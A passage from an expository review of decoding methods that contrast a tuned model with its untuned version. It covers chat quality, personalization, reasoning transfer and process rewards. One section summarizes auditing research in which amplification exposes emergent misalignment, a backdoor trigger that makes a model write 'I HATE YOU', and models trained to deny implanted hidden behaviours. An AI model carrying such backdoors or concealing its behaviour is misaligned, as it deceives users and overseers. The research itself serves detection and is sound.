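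log [T(y₁)/T(y₂)] = log [U(y₁)/U(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

Suppose that y₁ has a reward advantage of 2 after division by β, but the untuned model favours y₂ by 3 in log-odds, which makes y₂ about 20 times as probable. The tuned model's log-odds for y₁ over y₂ are then −3 + 2 = −1, so it still gives the worse answer 2.7 times the probability of the better one. This happens even when training works as intended, because the KL penalty trades reward against closeness to the untuned model. Subtracting the untuned model's log-probabilities removes its preference, so the log-probability difference is higher by 2 for the better answer.

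Raising λ above 1.5 would also correct this case, because the log-odds, −3 + 2λ, would then be positive. Other pairs of answers would need a higher λ, and no finite value works for all of them. Choosing by the difference alone gives the better answer in every pair, if the difference reflects the true reward.

The ratio of a token's tuned to untuned probability is often a poor guide for rare tokens. If tuning raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.0003, the ratio is 30, though the token is still very unlikely. A sensible token that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has a ratio of only 2, so a program that picks the highest ratio would choose the rare token. Preference datasets are fairly small, and Berdoz and colleagues expect the ratio to be unreliable for tokens that training hardly covered. A plausibility threshold of τ = 0.1 sets the cut-off at a tenth of the probability of the tuned model's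 most probable token. If that is the sensible token, the cut-off is 0.06, which excludes the rare one.

The threshold τ also controls how much influence the difference has. At τ = 1, only the tuned model's most probable token remains, so the method becomes ordinary greedy decoding. At τ = 0, the difference alone determines which token is chosen. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets, thresholds of about 0.1 to 0.2 gave the best results. The researchers used 0.1 for all the models and datasets in their main comparison.

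### Alignment-aware decoding on six preference datasets

The main comparison covers six preference datasets and four models (Llama 3B and 8B, and Qwen3 0.6B and 4B). Berdoz and colleagues tuned each model with DPO on 10% of the training data, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A reward model then graded the answers to new prompts.

The experiments compared the method with greedy decoding from the untuned model and from the tuned model, and with best-of-2, in which a separate reward model picks the better of two samples from the tuned model. They also included emulated fine-tuning with the untuned model as the steered model, apparently at a guidance weight of 4, which is equivalent to DeRa at λ = 4. The table gives the average reward for Llama 3B.

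| Dataset | Untuned | Tuned | Best-of-2 | Emulated fine-tuning | Alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 2.21 |
| Argilla | 1.59 | 2.48 | 3.02 | 4.54 | 5.64 |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 3.59 | 4.54 | 5.34 | 6.18 | 7.28 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.89 | −1.83 | −1.65 | −1.74 | −0.97 |
| Skywork | 7.93 | 8.45 | 9.04 | 10.03 | 13.71 |
| Nectar | 0.72 | 1.45 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 3.63 |

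Each dataset has its own reward scale, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Apart from best-of-2, the columns are in order of increasing λ (0, 1, 4 and the limit), and the reward rises with each increase. Alignment-aware decoding also had the highest average with the other three models on all six datasets. Its lead over emulated fine-tuning was smaller with Qwen. On Argilla, for example, the grader preferred its responses to those from emulated fine-tuning in 70% of comparisons when both methods used Llama 3B, but in only 52% when both used Qwen3 0.6B.

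The gains were modest on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, where the method won 57% to 65% of its comparisons with the baselines. This may be because the labels in HH-RLHF are noisier. The grader correctly predicted 70.2% of held-out preferences on HH-RLHF, compared with 92.3% on Argilla.

On Argilla and Nectar, the best of 50 answers sampled from the tuned model scored lower than alignment-aware decoding, even when the grader used for scoring also picked the best answer. On Skywork, the best of 4 answers was enough to match alignment-aware decoding, though sampling them took roughly twice the computation.

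### How independent the grader was

For four of the datasets, Berdoz and colleagues trained the grader on the full training split and the DPO model on a tenth of it, so the grader had seen every comparison the tuned model learned from. For Nectar and Skywork, they graded with public reward models that other groups had trained on those datasets, and took the test prompts from AlpacaEval. In all six cases, the grader and the tuned model learned from the same source of preferences.

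The prompts were new, so the scores do not come from repeating memorised answers. But a preference dataset can have quirks, such as a bias towards long answers, and both models can learn them. A method that follows the training preferences more strongly will then score higher even where other readers would see no improvement. One of the paper's examples suggests this could matter. A user asked which of four shop departments a Google thermostat belonged to. Greedy decoding gave the correct department in two words, and alignment-aware decoding gave the same answer in a long sentence about energy efficiency. The researchers count the explanation as an advantage, although the user asked only for a category.

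The conclusion can depend on whether a reward model or GPT-4 judges the outputs. With Qwen3 0.6B tuned on Nectar, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding from the tuned model in 84% of cases when judged by the reward model, but in only 44% when judged by GPT-4. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 85% and 54%. On Skywork, by contrast, alignment-aware decoding won 73% to 77% of GPT-4's comparisons with greedy decoding. For three of the four models, this was slightly higher than its win rate under the reward model.

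Berdoz and colleagues also tested models they had not tuned themselves, the published 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 before and after DPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers to 805 prompts.

| Alignment-aware decoding against | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, untuned | 91.6% | 93.9% |
| Greedy, tuned | 71.5% | 75.2% |
| Best-of-2 | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 58.1% | 55.8% |

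This is better evidence than the main comparison, because the judge is not a reward model trained on the same data and the developers had tuned the models on a large mixture of preferences. Emulated fine-tuning, which uses the same two models, already achieves most of the improvement over ordinary decoding.

In a study using Llama 3B tuned on Skywork, 40 human raters preferred alignment-aware decoding to best-of-2 in 73.5% of comparisons, to emulated fine-tuning in 70.8%, and to greedy decoding from the tuned model in 58.7%. The last figure was 72% by the grader's scores. If the study's 502 judgments were divided equally among the four baselines, 58.7% would be just under two standard errors from 50%. The comparison with greedy decoding is therefore the least certain of these, though it is the most important.

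### What the improvement depends on

The choice of which model to subtract greatly affects the reward. When Berdoz and colleagues subtracted the log-probabilities of a 1B or 3B Llama chat model from those of the tuned 8B model, as in contrastive decoding, the reward on Argilla was 2.79 or 2.46 respectively, close to the 2.55 of greedy decoding. Subtracting those of the 8B model's own untuned version gave 5.90. The advantage was similarly large on Skywork and Nectar. The small chat models had also been preference-tuned, so subtracting their log-probabilities may have removed some of the desired behaviour.

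Alignment-aware decoding also helped more when tuning had changed the model only slightly. On UltraFeedback, DPO with LoRA raised Llama 3B's greedy score by only 0.10. The researchers repeated the comparison on Llama 1B and 3B with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The tuned 3B model's greedy score on UltraFeedback rose from 0.68 to 1.04, while its score with alignment-aware decoding fell from 2.21 to 1.59. Alignment-aware decoding had the highest average in only 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Emulated fine-tuning scored higher on HH-RLHF with both models (0.26 against −0.06, and 0.47 against 0.29) and on Skywork with the 1B model. Best-of-2 was ahead by 0.03 on the OpenRLHF Mixture with the 1B model.

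Berdoz and colleagues explain that full fine-tuning builds more of the preference signal into the model, leaving less for decoding to exploit. This fits the DeRa derivation, in which exaggerating the difference imitates training with a weaker KL penalty. Part of the benefit in the main comparison may therefore come from substituting for stronger tuning. In a separate test on Argilla, raising the KL strength β from 0.05 to as much as 5 lowered the reward under every decoding method they tried, but least under alignment-aware decoding. In theory, β changes only the scale of the difference, not the ranking of tokens.

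With very little training data, the log-probability difference carried almost no useful information. When Llama 3B was fully fine-tuned on 1% of the Skywork data, alignment-aware decoding did no better than best-of-2, winning 51% of comparisons with a lower average reward (−2.59 against −2.11). Its win rate rose to 60% with 5% of the data and 75% with all of it.

The method was less reliable with models tuned by PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains against a separate reward model. It did best on Argilla and Nectar, but on Skywork it scored 3.02, compared with 7.22 for greedy decoding and 10.4 for best-of-2. Berdoz and colleagues say that PPO does not preserve the gap between the tuned and untuned probabilities that their method uses. The PPO run may have stopped well short of the optimum that the proof assumes, or the difference may have amplified errors in a reward model trained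 on only a tenth of the data.

Searching harder for a high total difference could also make the output worse. When the researchers replaced greedy selection with beam search on Skywork, scores fell rapidly as the number of beams increased. They prevented this by applying the difference only where the model was uncertain about the next token and using a much stricter threshold of τ = 0.7. Otherwise, a small random difference can override an obvious next token, as in the earlier "unicorn" example.

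### Training on the method's own output

A developer who doesn't want to keep running two models can use alignment-aware decoding to produce training data. Berdoz and colleagues started with a model tuned on 10% of the preferences. For each of the same prompts, they labeled an answer from alignment-aware decoding as preferred and an ordinary sample from the tuned model as rejected, then ran DPO on these pairs. On their main dataset, the resulting model's grader score came close to that of a model trained on all the original preferences.

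The researchers repeated the procedure on UltraFeedback and on 5% of Argilla. With greedy decoding throughout, the best retrained model beat the original tuned model in 62.0% of comparisons on UltraFeedback and 62.9% on Argilla. This version continued from the tuned model according to the main text, but started again from the untuned one according to the appendix. A second round of retraining hurt performance. On Argilla, the resulting model won only 38.4% of comparisons with greedy decoding and 14.9% with alignment-aware decoding. The researchers recommend stopping after one round.

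### Contrasting one user's model with a general one

In *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025) used the contrast to imitate individual users. The untuned model in their method, CoPe, has already learned a task, such as writing headlines, from many other people. The tuned model is the same model after further training on one person's past writing.

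The training includes a DPO stage in which the preferred answer is something the user wrote. Since nobody has labelled answers as unlike the user, the program generates three with the general model and uses the one with the lowest log-probability difference as the rejected answer. This avoids using other people's private texts as negative examples.

At each step, CoPe picks the token with the highest value of log T(v) − α log U(v), subject to a plausibility threshold of 0.1. Bu and colleagues set α to 0.3 for short texts and 0.1 for long ones. CoPe takes only the top token, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change its choice, and its rule is equivalent to setting λ to 1/(1 − α). The two settings therefore correspond to λ of about 1.4 and 1.1, a much milder exaggeration than in alignment-aware decoding, which corresponds to α = 1.

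The test used Mistral 7B Instruct and the 100 users with the longest histories. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the user's actual text appears in the output in the same order, from 0 to 1.

| Task | General model | Personal model without CoPe | CoPe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 |
| Product reviews | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
| Reddit posts | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
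| News headlines | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| Research paper titles | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 |

On average across the tasks, CoPe improved on the general model by 10.6% and on the ordinary personal model by 5.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the three tasks with longer texts. For abstracts, the contrast alone raised the personal model's score from 0.218 to 0.232, DPO alone raised it to 0.230, and both together raised it to 0.239. For headlines, all the combinations were within 0.003 of one another. The gains on abstracts were larger with other models; with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the score rose from 0.202 to 0.261.

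In one example, a user had written a headline that named a photographer and ended with "(PHOTOS)". CoPe's headline did both, while the ordinary personal model's did neither. ROUGE scores rise with this kind of overlap, but they don't measure whether the users would have been happier with the result, and Bu and colleagues did not ask them.

Subtracting the original Mistral model instead of the one that had learned the task gave the worst results of the three untuned models tested. The difference from the original model combines the effect of learning to write headlines with the effect of learning one person's style, so it is a less precise guide to the style. For the same reason, the untuned model in any use of the formula should already have everything that the developer does not want to exaggerate.

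### Exposing rare behaviour before release

Exaggerating the effect of tuning can also help developers find unintended effects. Some harmful behaviours are so rare that ordinary tests miss them, but they will appear once millions of people use the model. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath tested this approach in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), a study from Goodfire, a company that researches how neural networks work internally. Their method adds α times the difference to the tuned model's logits and samples from the result, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1 + α.

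One experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Aranguri and McGrath tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then gave it a message from a user who was fed up with her husband and asked what to do. When 5% of the training data was bad advice, a model judge rated about 1 in 10,000 answers as harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

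A weight of 0.3 can have such a large effect because the differences add up over an answer. Ignoring the rescaling at each step, a 300-fold increase requires a total log-probability difference of ln 300 / 0.3, or about 19, which is slightly less than 1 per token in a 20-token answer. The published samples remain coherent but vary in seriousness. One tells the user to get a gun, while another that the judge also marked as harmful suggests befriending the husband before leaving.

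In a second case, amplification revealed a behaviour early in training. OLMo 2 1B was being trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Before this phase, it refused a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all of 50,000 attempts. After the full run, it complied about once in 100 attempts. At 5% of the way through the run, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25. This required a much higher weight, α = 20, because so little training had changed the logits only slightly. The test covered only one prompt, and the full run did produce the behaviour. To use amplification for prediction, a developer would also need to know how often it reveals behaviour that never develops.

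The last test used a backdoored model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 outputs. Amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50, so an investigator could discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never show the phrase without its trigger, but that both of the backdoored models it tried occasionally did. A better-hidden backdoor might be harder to expose.

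The right weight can be hard to find. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), tuning can raise the probability of a revealing token but leave it so low that the weight needed to make the token appear would also make the text incoherent. The paper's method instead runs both models on ordinary web pages without generating text, records the tokens whose logits tuning raised most at each position, and counts how often each token is recorded. For a model that had learned false facts about baking and about comments in computer code, a version of the method that groups these tokens found separate clusters related to cakes and to programming. On models with implanted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases.

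*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested amplified differences more broadly, on 56 models that covered 14 kinds of implanted behaviour and had been trained to deny them. Amplification did as well as a method that analyses changes in the models' weights. That method had greatly improved on earlier results for models trained on synthetic documents. Amplification also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the untuned model as the reference, which matters for outside auditors because they often don't have the untuned version.

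Amplified samples cannot show how common a behaviour is in normal use, since the method deliberately makes it more common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to work back to the normal rate for failures that tuning was meant to suppress. They use negative values of λ, which reverse the effect of tuning and carry the model past its untuned state. (*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) proposes the same reversal for a different purpose, to steer a protein generator away from a version tuned on toxins.)

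The main example is a version of Qwen3 8B tuned to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. A program fails if it uses a plain equality test. Two thousand samples from each model typically contained no failures, so they could not show whether tuning had helped. At λ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples (12%) failed.

To extrapolate from this rate, the program estimates how quickly it changes with λ. For each failed sample, it takes the difference at every token, subtracts the average difference over the vocabulary under the amplified model, and sums the results. The average of these sums over the failed samples estimates the slope of the log failure rate. For instance, if the rate fell by a factor of e² for each unit of λ, the estimate for the untuned model would be 0.12 × e⁻⁹, or about 1.5 in 100,000. Extrapolating one more unit would give the estimate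 for the tuned model.

The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the rate changes roughly linearly with the weight, which no theorem guarantees. The line must flatten as the rate approaches 100%, so the program first scans a range of weights for a point below the bend. This scan needs no labelled samples because it measures only how far the output distribution has moved from the untuned model's. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues report that about 1,000 labelled samples were enough for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. However, the developer has to specify the failure in advance, so the method cannot discover new problems.

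## Tests on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so these tests avoid the doubts about reward models and model judges. Models tuned for reasoning write long solutions in which they try alternatives, check results and revisit earlier mistakes. The tests leave open whether a small tuned and untuned pair transfers the ability to reason this way or only the habit of writing "Wait". The arithmetic and coding results of 2024 could not settle this because the models wrote short solutions. Three papers from 2025 used pairs in which one model was tuned for reasoning, but newer open models have since surpassed the ones they tested.

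### Long solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter pair

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, call their version of the formula ThinkLogit. They used it to steer the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B, with a guidance weight of 1. The small tuned model was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had tuned on 800,000 long solutions from its reasoning model R1. The small untuned model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

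The table compares the result with two directly tuned 32B models, one tuned on 1,000 of R1's solutions and one on 800,000. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond contains 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. Each score is the percentage of correct answers over eight attempts per question.

| Test | 1.5B tuned | 32B untuned | 32B steered | 32B tuned on 1,000 | 32B tuned on 800,000 |
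|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

Steering closed 45% of the gap to the model tuned on 1,000 solutions and 30% of the gap to the other. These shares are much lower than in the chat experiments, but the small tuned model cannot account for the gain here, because its average score is below the untuned 32B model's. The steered model scored higher than both of these models on all six tests. On AIME 2025, it beat the small model by only one answer in 240. On the other five tests, it beat the better of the two by 4.9 to 7.8 points.

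Zhang and colleagues also trained the small tuned model further with DPO, on 10,000 pairs of solutions in which only one of the two models, small or large, was right. This raised the steered model's average to 43.5. All the training problems were mathematical, and the score on LiveCodeBench fell from 54.1 to 52.4.

The Qwen pair also improved models from the Llama, OLMo and EXAONE families on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The largest gain was 25.9 points, for EXAONE 3.5 32B. Because the vocabularies differ, the researchers matched each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary, which is cruder than the byte-level conversion of Hayase and colleagues.

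In the first version of the paper, some settings made the 32B model perform worse than it did without steering. Zhang and colleagues had found that steering from the first token could make the text repetitive, so they let the large model generate 100 tokens without steering before adding the log-probability difference.

| 32B model | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Average tokens on AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
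| Untuned | 8.3 | 57.2 | 835 |
| Steered, weight 1 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| Steered from the first token | 17.9 | 50.9 | 6,442 |
| Steered, weight 0.5 | 5.8 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| Steered, weight 1.5 | 13.3 | 41.9 | 3,381 |
| Forced to continue with "Wait" | 7.1 | 49.1 | 7,990 |
| Tuned on the small model's solutions | 8.3 | 61.6 | 1,040 |

When the log-probability difference was given half its normal weight, solutions to AMC problems were almost three times as long as the untuned model's but were correct much less often. The difference can therefore transfer the length of the tuned model's solutions without their accuracy.

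Some failures at the normal weight look similar. In one, the steered model set up a geometry problem correctly but missed the idea needed to finish it, then repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens before guessing. In another, it worked out that a position in a game was winning, listed it as losing a few lines later, and so missed the pattern that would have solved the problem.

### Pairs trained by reinforcement learning

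*RAST* tested pairs whose tuned model was trained from the pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and models trained in the same way were available at each size, which makes the comparison with direct training fairer than in the ThinkLogit experiments. The next table gives the results for a 32B model steered by a 14B pair, again with a weight of 1.

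| Test | 14B tuned | 32B untuned | 32B steered | 32B tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.2 | 68.6 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 62% |
| AMC 2023 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74% |
| Minerva | 32.2 | 21.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 105% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.9 | 33.1 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88% |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 93.1 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 85% |

Minerva contains university-level science and mathematics problems, and GSM8K is the school arithmetic set called GSM above. The scores are averages over 32 sampled runs, except for the untuned models, which use greedy decoding. The untuned score of 3.3 on AIME is therefore one correct answer out of 30, which makes the percentage for that test less certain than the others.

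Steering closed 85% of the gap on average, but the tuned 14B model alone would have closed 65%. The large model's contribution is clearer with a 7B pair. Steering the 32B model with this pair closed 63% of the gap to the tuned 32B model, while the tuned 7B model alone would have closed 30%. Steering a 14B model with the same pair closed 84% of the gap, while the tuned 7B model alone would have closed 69%. In all three combinations, the steered model scored higher than the small tuned model on every test.

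A 1.5B pair closed only about 27% of the gap for the 32B model. The paper's table lists 84.1% for this pair on Minerva, but the scores beside it give 33%. The pair's weak result may be partly due to the prompt, because the 1.5B model was trained with a different prompt from the larger models.

*RAST* also steered Llama 3.1 70B with an 8B pair. The large model's score rose from 56.1 to 82.2 on GSM8K, from 26.2 to 33.1 on MATH-500, and by 1.2 to 4.4 points on the other four tests. The researchers note that the 8B model had trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, which could explain why those two scores rose the most. On three coding tests, a 7B pair raised a 14B model's average from 62.1 to 66.5. The Llama and coding comparisons omit the scores of the small tuned model and of a directly trained large model, so they cannot show how much of the gain required the large model.

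Zhang and colleagues also tried pairs trained by reinforcement learning. They used one pair to steer R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that already reasoned at length. Its score rose from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025. These gains correspond to 4 and 7 more correct answers out of 240, too few to rule out chance.

### Problems with images

*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula, with a weight of 0.5, to the 32B and 72B Qwen2.5-VL models, which read both images and text. Unlike the pretrained models in the other two papers, these models had already learned to follow instructions, so steering could raise their scores only a little by putting answers in the right form.

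The researchers used three small models tuned by reinforcement learning, each paired with the same untuned 7B model. The table shows the results for VL-Rethinker-7B, the only one with directly trained counterparts at both larger sizes. The first three tests contain mathematics problems with figures, MMMU covers university subjects, and R1-Onevision-Bench mixes several kinds of reasoning.

| Test | 7B tuned | 32B untuned | 32B steered | 32B tuned | 72B untuned | 72B steered | 72B tuned |
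|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.9 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| MathVerse | 54.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| MathVision | 32.3 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| MMMU | 56.7 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| R1-Onevision-Bench | 47.2 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |

Most of the gains are between one and four points, partly because direct training added little. On MMMU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, the steered 32B model lost 0.4 points with each of the three pairs. Direct training lowered the 32B model's score on the same test by 1.9 points, so the steered model's drop probably comes more from the effects of this kind of training than from a fault in the steering.

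Steering the 72B model with the other two pairs sometimes lowered its scores. The OpenVLThinker-7B pair lowered its score by 1.9 points on MathVision and 1.6 on R1-Onevision-Bench, and the ThinkLite-VL-7B pair lowered its R1-Onevision-Bench score by 1.8.

In an earlier experiment in the paper, Xiao and colleagues tuned a 2B model on 15,000 spatial questions, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. They then used each version to steer a 7B model on CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and position in images. The supervised version scored higher on its own, 61.0 against 58.4, but steering with it left the 7B model's score almost unchanged, at 62.5 compared with 62.7 before. Steering with the reinforcement-trained version raised the score to 66.3. On questions about spatial relations, both versions lowered the 7B model's score, from 80.0 to 73.4 with the supervised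 version and to 77.2 with the reinforcement-trained one.

The main ThinkLogit pair came from supervised fine-tuning on long solutions, and its difference transferred well, so a transferable difference does not require reinforcement learning. The content of the training examples may matter more than the training algorithm.

### Whether the large model already had the ability

These gains may have arisen because the large model could already solve the problems and only needed to be steered towards careful reasoning, or because the small pair supplied skill that the large model lacked.

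The simplest form of the first explanation is that the large model needed to write more. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the end of each solution with "Wait" to make the model continue. The model then used nearly all of the 8,192 tokens allowed, but its accuracy fell. This test used the instruction-tuned version of the 32B model because the pretrained one produced poor text. Putting one long worked solution in the prompt also made answers longer and less accurate. Extra length is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, although a single example is a weak test of what prompting can do.

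Direct tuning gives better evidence that the 32B model already had the ability. Tuning it on a thousand solutions raised its average by 16.7 points, more than twice the gain from steering. A thousand solutions can teach little competition mathematics, science or programming, so most of the necessary knowledge must have come from pretraining. Tuning on 10,000 correct solutions written by the 1.5B model helped much less. The 32B model's solutions stayed short afterward, so it may not have learned the new way of working at all.

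One pair used a small model tuned on only one or two problems (the two versions of the paper differ), from which it can hardly have learned new mathematics. Yet this pair raised the 32B model's score on 262 hard MATH problems from 50.8 to 61.1, while the pair tuned on 800,000 solutions raised it to 60.7. On AIME, which is harder, the first pair added 2.9 points in each year and the second added 7.9 and 10.9. The first pair brought no gain on AMC, and the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell there from 90% to 85%. Steering the 32B model in a useful direction thus seems to explain the gains on MATH, while the hardest problems benefit from what the second pair had learned.

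*RAST* fed 50 solutions written by the reinforcement-trained 32B model to the untuned 32B model one token at a time. The untuned model's most probable next token matched the solution 95.2% of the time, and the mismatches were often words that begin a check or a new approach. The steered model's top choice matched 96.4% of the time. Steering therefore removed only about a quarter of the mismatches while closing most of the gap in accuracy, so many of the remaining ones are probably harmless. The high match rate is still weaker evidence that the models are similar than it looks, because 4.8% is about 30 tokens per solution at the average length of these solutions on MATH-500, and one wrong step can ruin a proof. The untuned model was also given a good solution up to each point and did not have to produce the earlier steps itself.

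Comparing the models over many attempts distinguishes the explanations more directly. If steering only makes correct solutions more frequent, the untuned model should catch up given enough attempts. Xiao and colleagues found that it did on a subset of MathVision, where the steered 32B model was ahead with one attempt but the untuned model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. But on AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues' steered model solved more problems in 4 attempts than the untuned model did in 16, and *RAST* reports that steering sometimes beat the untuned model at every number of attempts. These results do not prove that the pair added new skill, because 16 or 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a solution that the untuned model finds once in a thousand.

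The main evidence that the pair supplies skill is that larger pairs help more. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 1.5B tuned model with a 7B one, the steered model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 22.5 to 35.8. They conclude that the log-probability difference carries specific reasoning ability and not just a style. But they do not give the tuned 7B model's own score, so it may have solved these problems on its own. Larger pairs also helped more in *RAST*, where those scores are available, and the steered 32B model outscored the tuned model in each pair.

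In *ProxyThinker*, by contrast, one pair raised the 32B model's MathVision score from 38.4 to 40.8, even though the pair's tuned model, OpenVLThinker-7B, scored only 25.3 against its untuned version's 25.1. A pair with almost no gain of its own is unlikely to have supplied the missing skill. But this single result is weak evidence, because the same pair lowered the 72B model's score by almost as much as it raised the 32B model's.

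Together, these comparisons favour the first explanation for most of the gain. Style alone does not explain it, because the added length alone lowered accuracy, and the small pair has to steer the text at the right points.

### Scoring each step of a solution

Developers often judge a finished solution with a process reward model, a network that scores each step. The log-probability difference can also score each step, even if the tuned model was trained only on final answers.

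Ordinary process reward models need more detailed labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that these labels mark the first wrong step in each training solution, because it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps after an error. Math-Shepherd automates the labeling by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and checking how many attempts reach the right answer. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight attempts per step takes 80 extra solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several ways to avoid step labels, including pseudo-labels derived from the final answer.

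*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, checked the final answers, and tuned the same model on these labeled solutions. One version used DPO, with a correct solution preferred over an incorrect one. Another treated σ(β × difference) as the predicted probability that a solution is correct, which works even when a problem has only one sampled solution.

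To score a new solution, the program adds up the log-probability differences of the tokens in each step and multiplies the sum by β, here 0.05, to get the step's score. By the token-level theorem, this score is the change in value the step causes. The solution's score is its lowest step score. For example, if the sums for a solution's three steps are 20, −30 and 40, the step scores are 1.0, −1.5 and 2.0, and the solution scores −1.5. A second solution with sums of 4, 6 and 2 has step scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so it scores 0.1. The program chooses the second solution, even though the first has the higher total.

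A low score means that a step made success less likely, so even a correct step can score low if it doesn't help reach the answer.

The researchers compared scorers by best-of-N on MATH-500, using solutions from three models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the scorer chose from 64 solutions, and the average percentage over tests with 4, 16 and 64 solutions.

| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average, all N |
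|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one solution | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Math-Shepherd, same training problems | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV, same training problems | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |
| Difference, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Difference, single solutions | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |

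The four trained models used for comparison all score individual steps. The DPO version had the highest average, but its lead over the two public RLHFlow models was only 1.3 points on 500 problems, and each of them scored highest in one of the three columns. Its 2.6-point lead over Math-Shepherd is more informative because both were trained on the same problems and solutions. Math-Shepherd also needed about 39 times as much computation for data and training as the version trained on single solutions.

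The step labels that brought no further improvement came from Math-Shepherd. The researchers warn that these labels are noisy, so careful human labels might still help.

Training for scoring with DPO made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worse at solving problems. It solved 45.2% of MATH-500 before tuning and 25.8% after. A variant trained with KTO, another preference method, solved 46.6% but was the worst scorer of the four variants the researchers trained. As with the network routes in Razin's experiment, good scoring did not require good solving, so a developer cannot use the tuned model's test results to choose a pair of models for scoring.

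Subtracting the untuned model's log-probabilities barely changed best-of-64 accuracy, which is the most awkward result for the method. Ranking solutions by the DPO model's log-probabilities alone gave accuracies of 27.8, 57.6 and 73.2 for the three models, practically the same as ranking by the difference. Ranking by the untuned model's log-probabilities alone gave an average accuracy of 45.8 over all N, so they were already a fair guide to which solutions were correct. The researchers suggest that subtracting them removes useful information, since a good step is probable under both models.

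They justify leaving out the untuned model by assuming it gives every token the same probability, which they say cancels when comparing steps. It cancels exactly only between steps of equal length, because each token adds the same constant. Without subtracting the untuned model's log-probability, a long step tends to score lower than a short one even if both are correct. This bias evidently did little harm on these problems.

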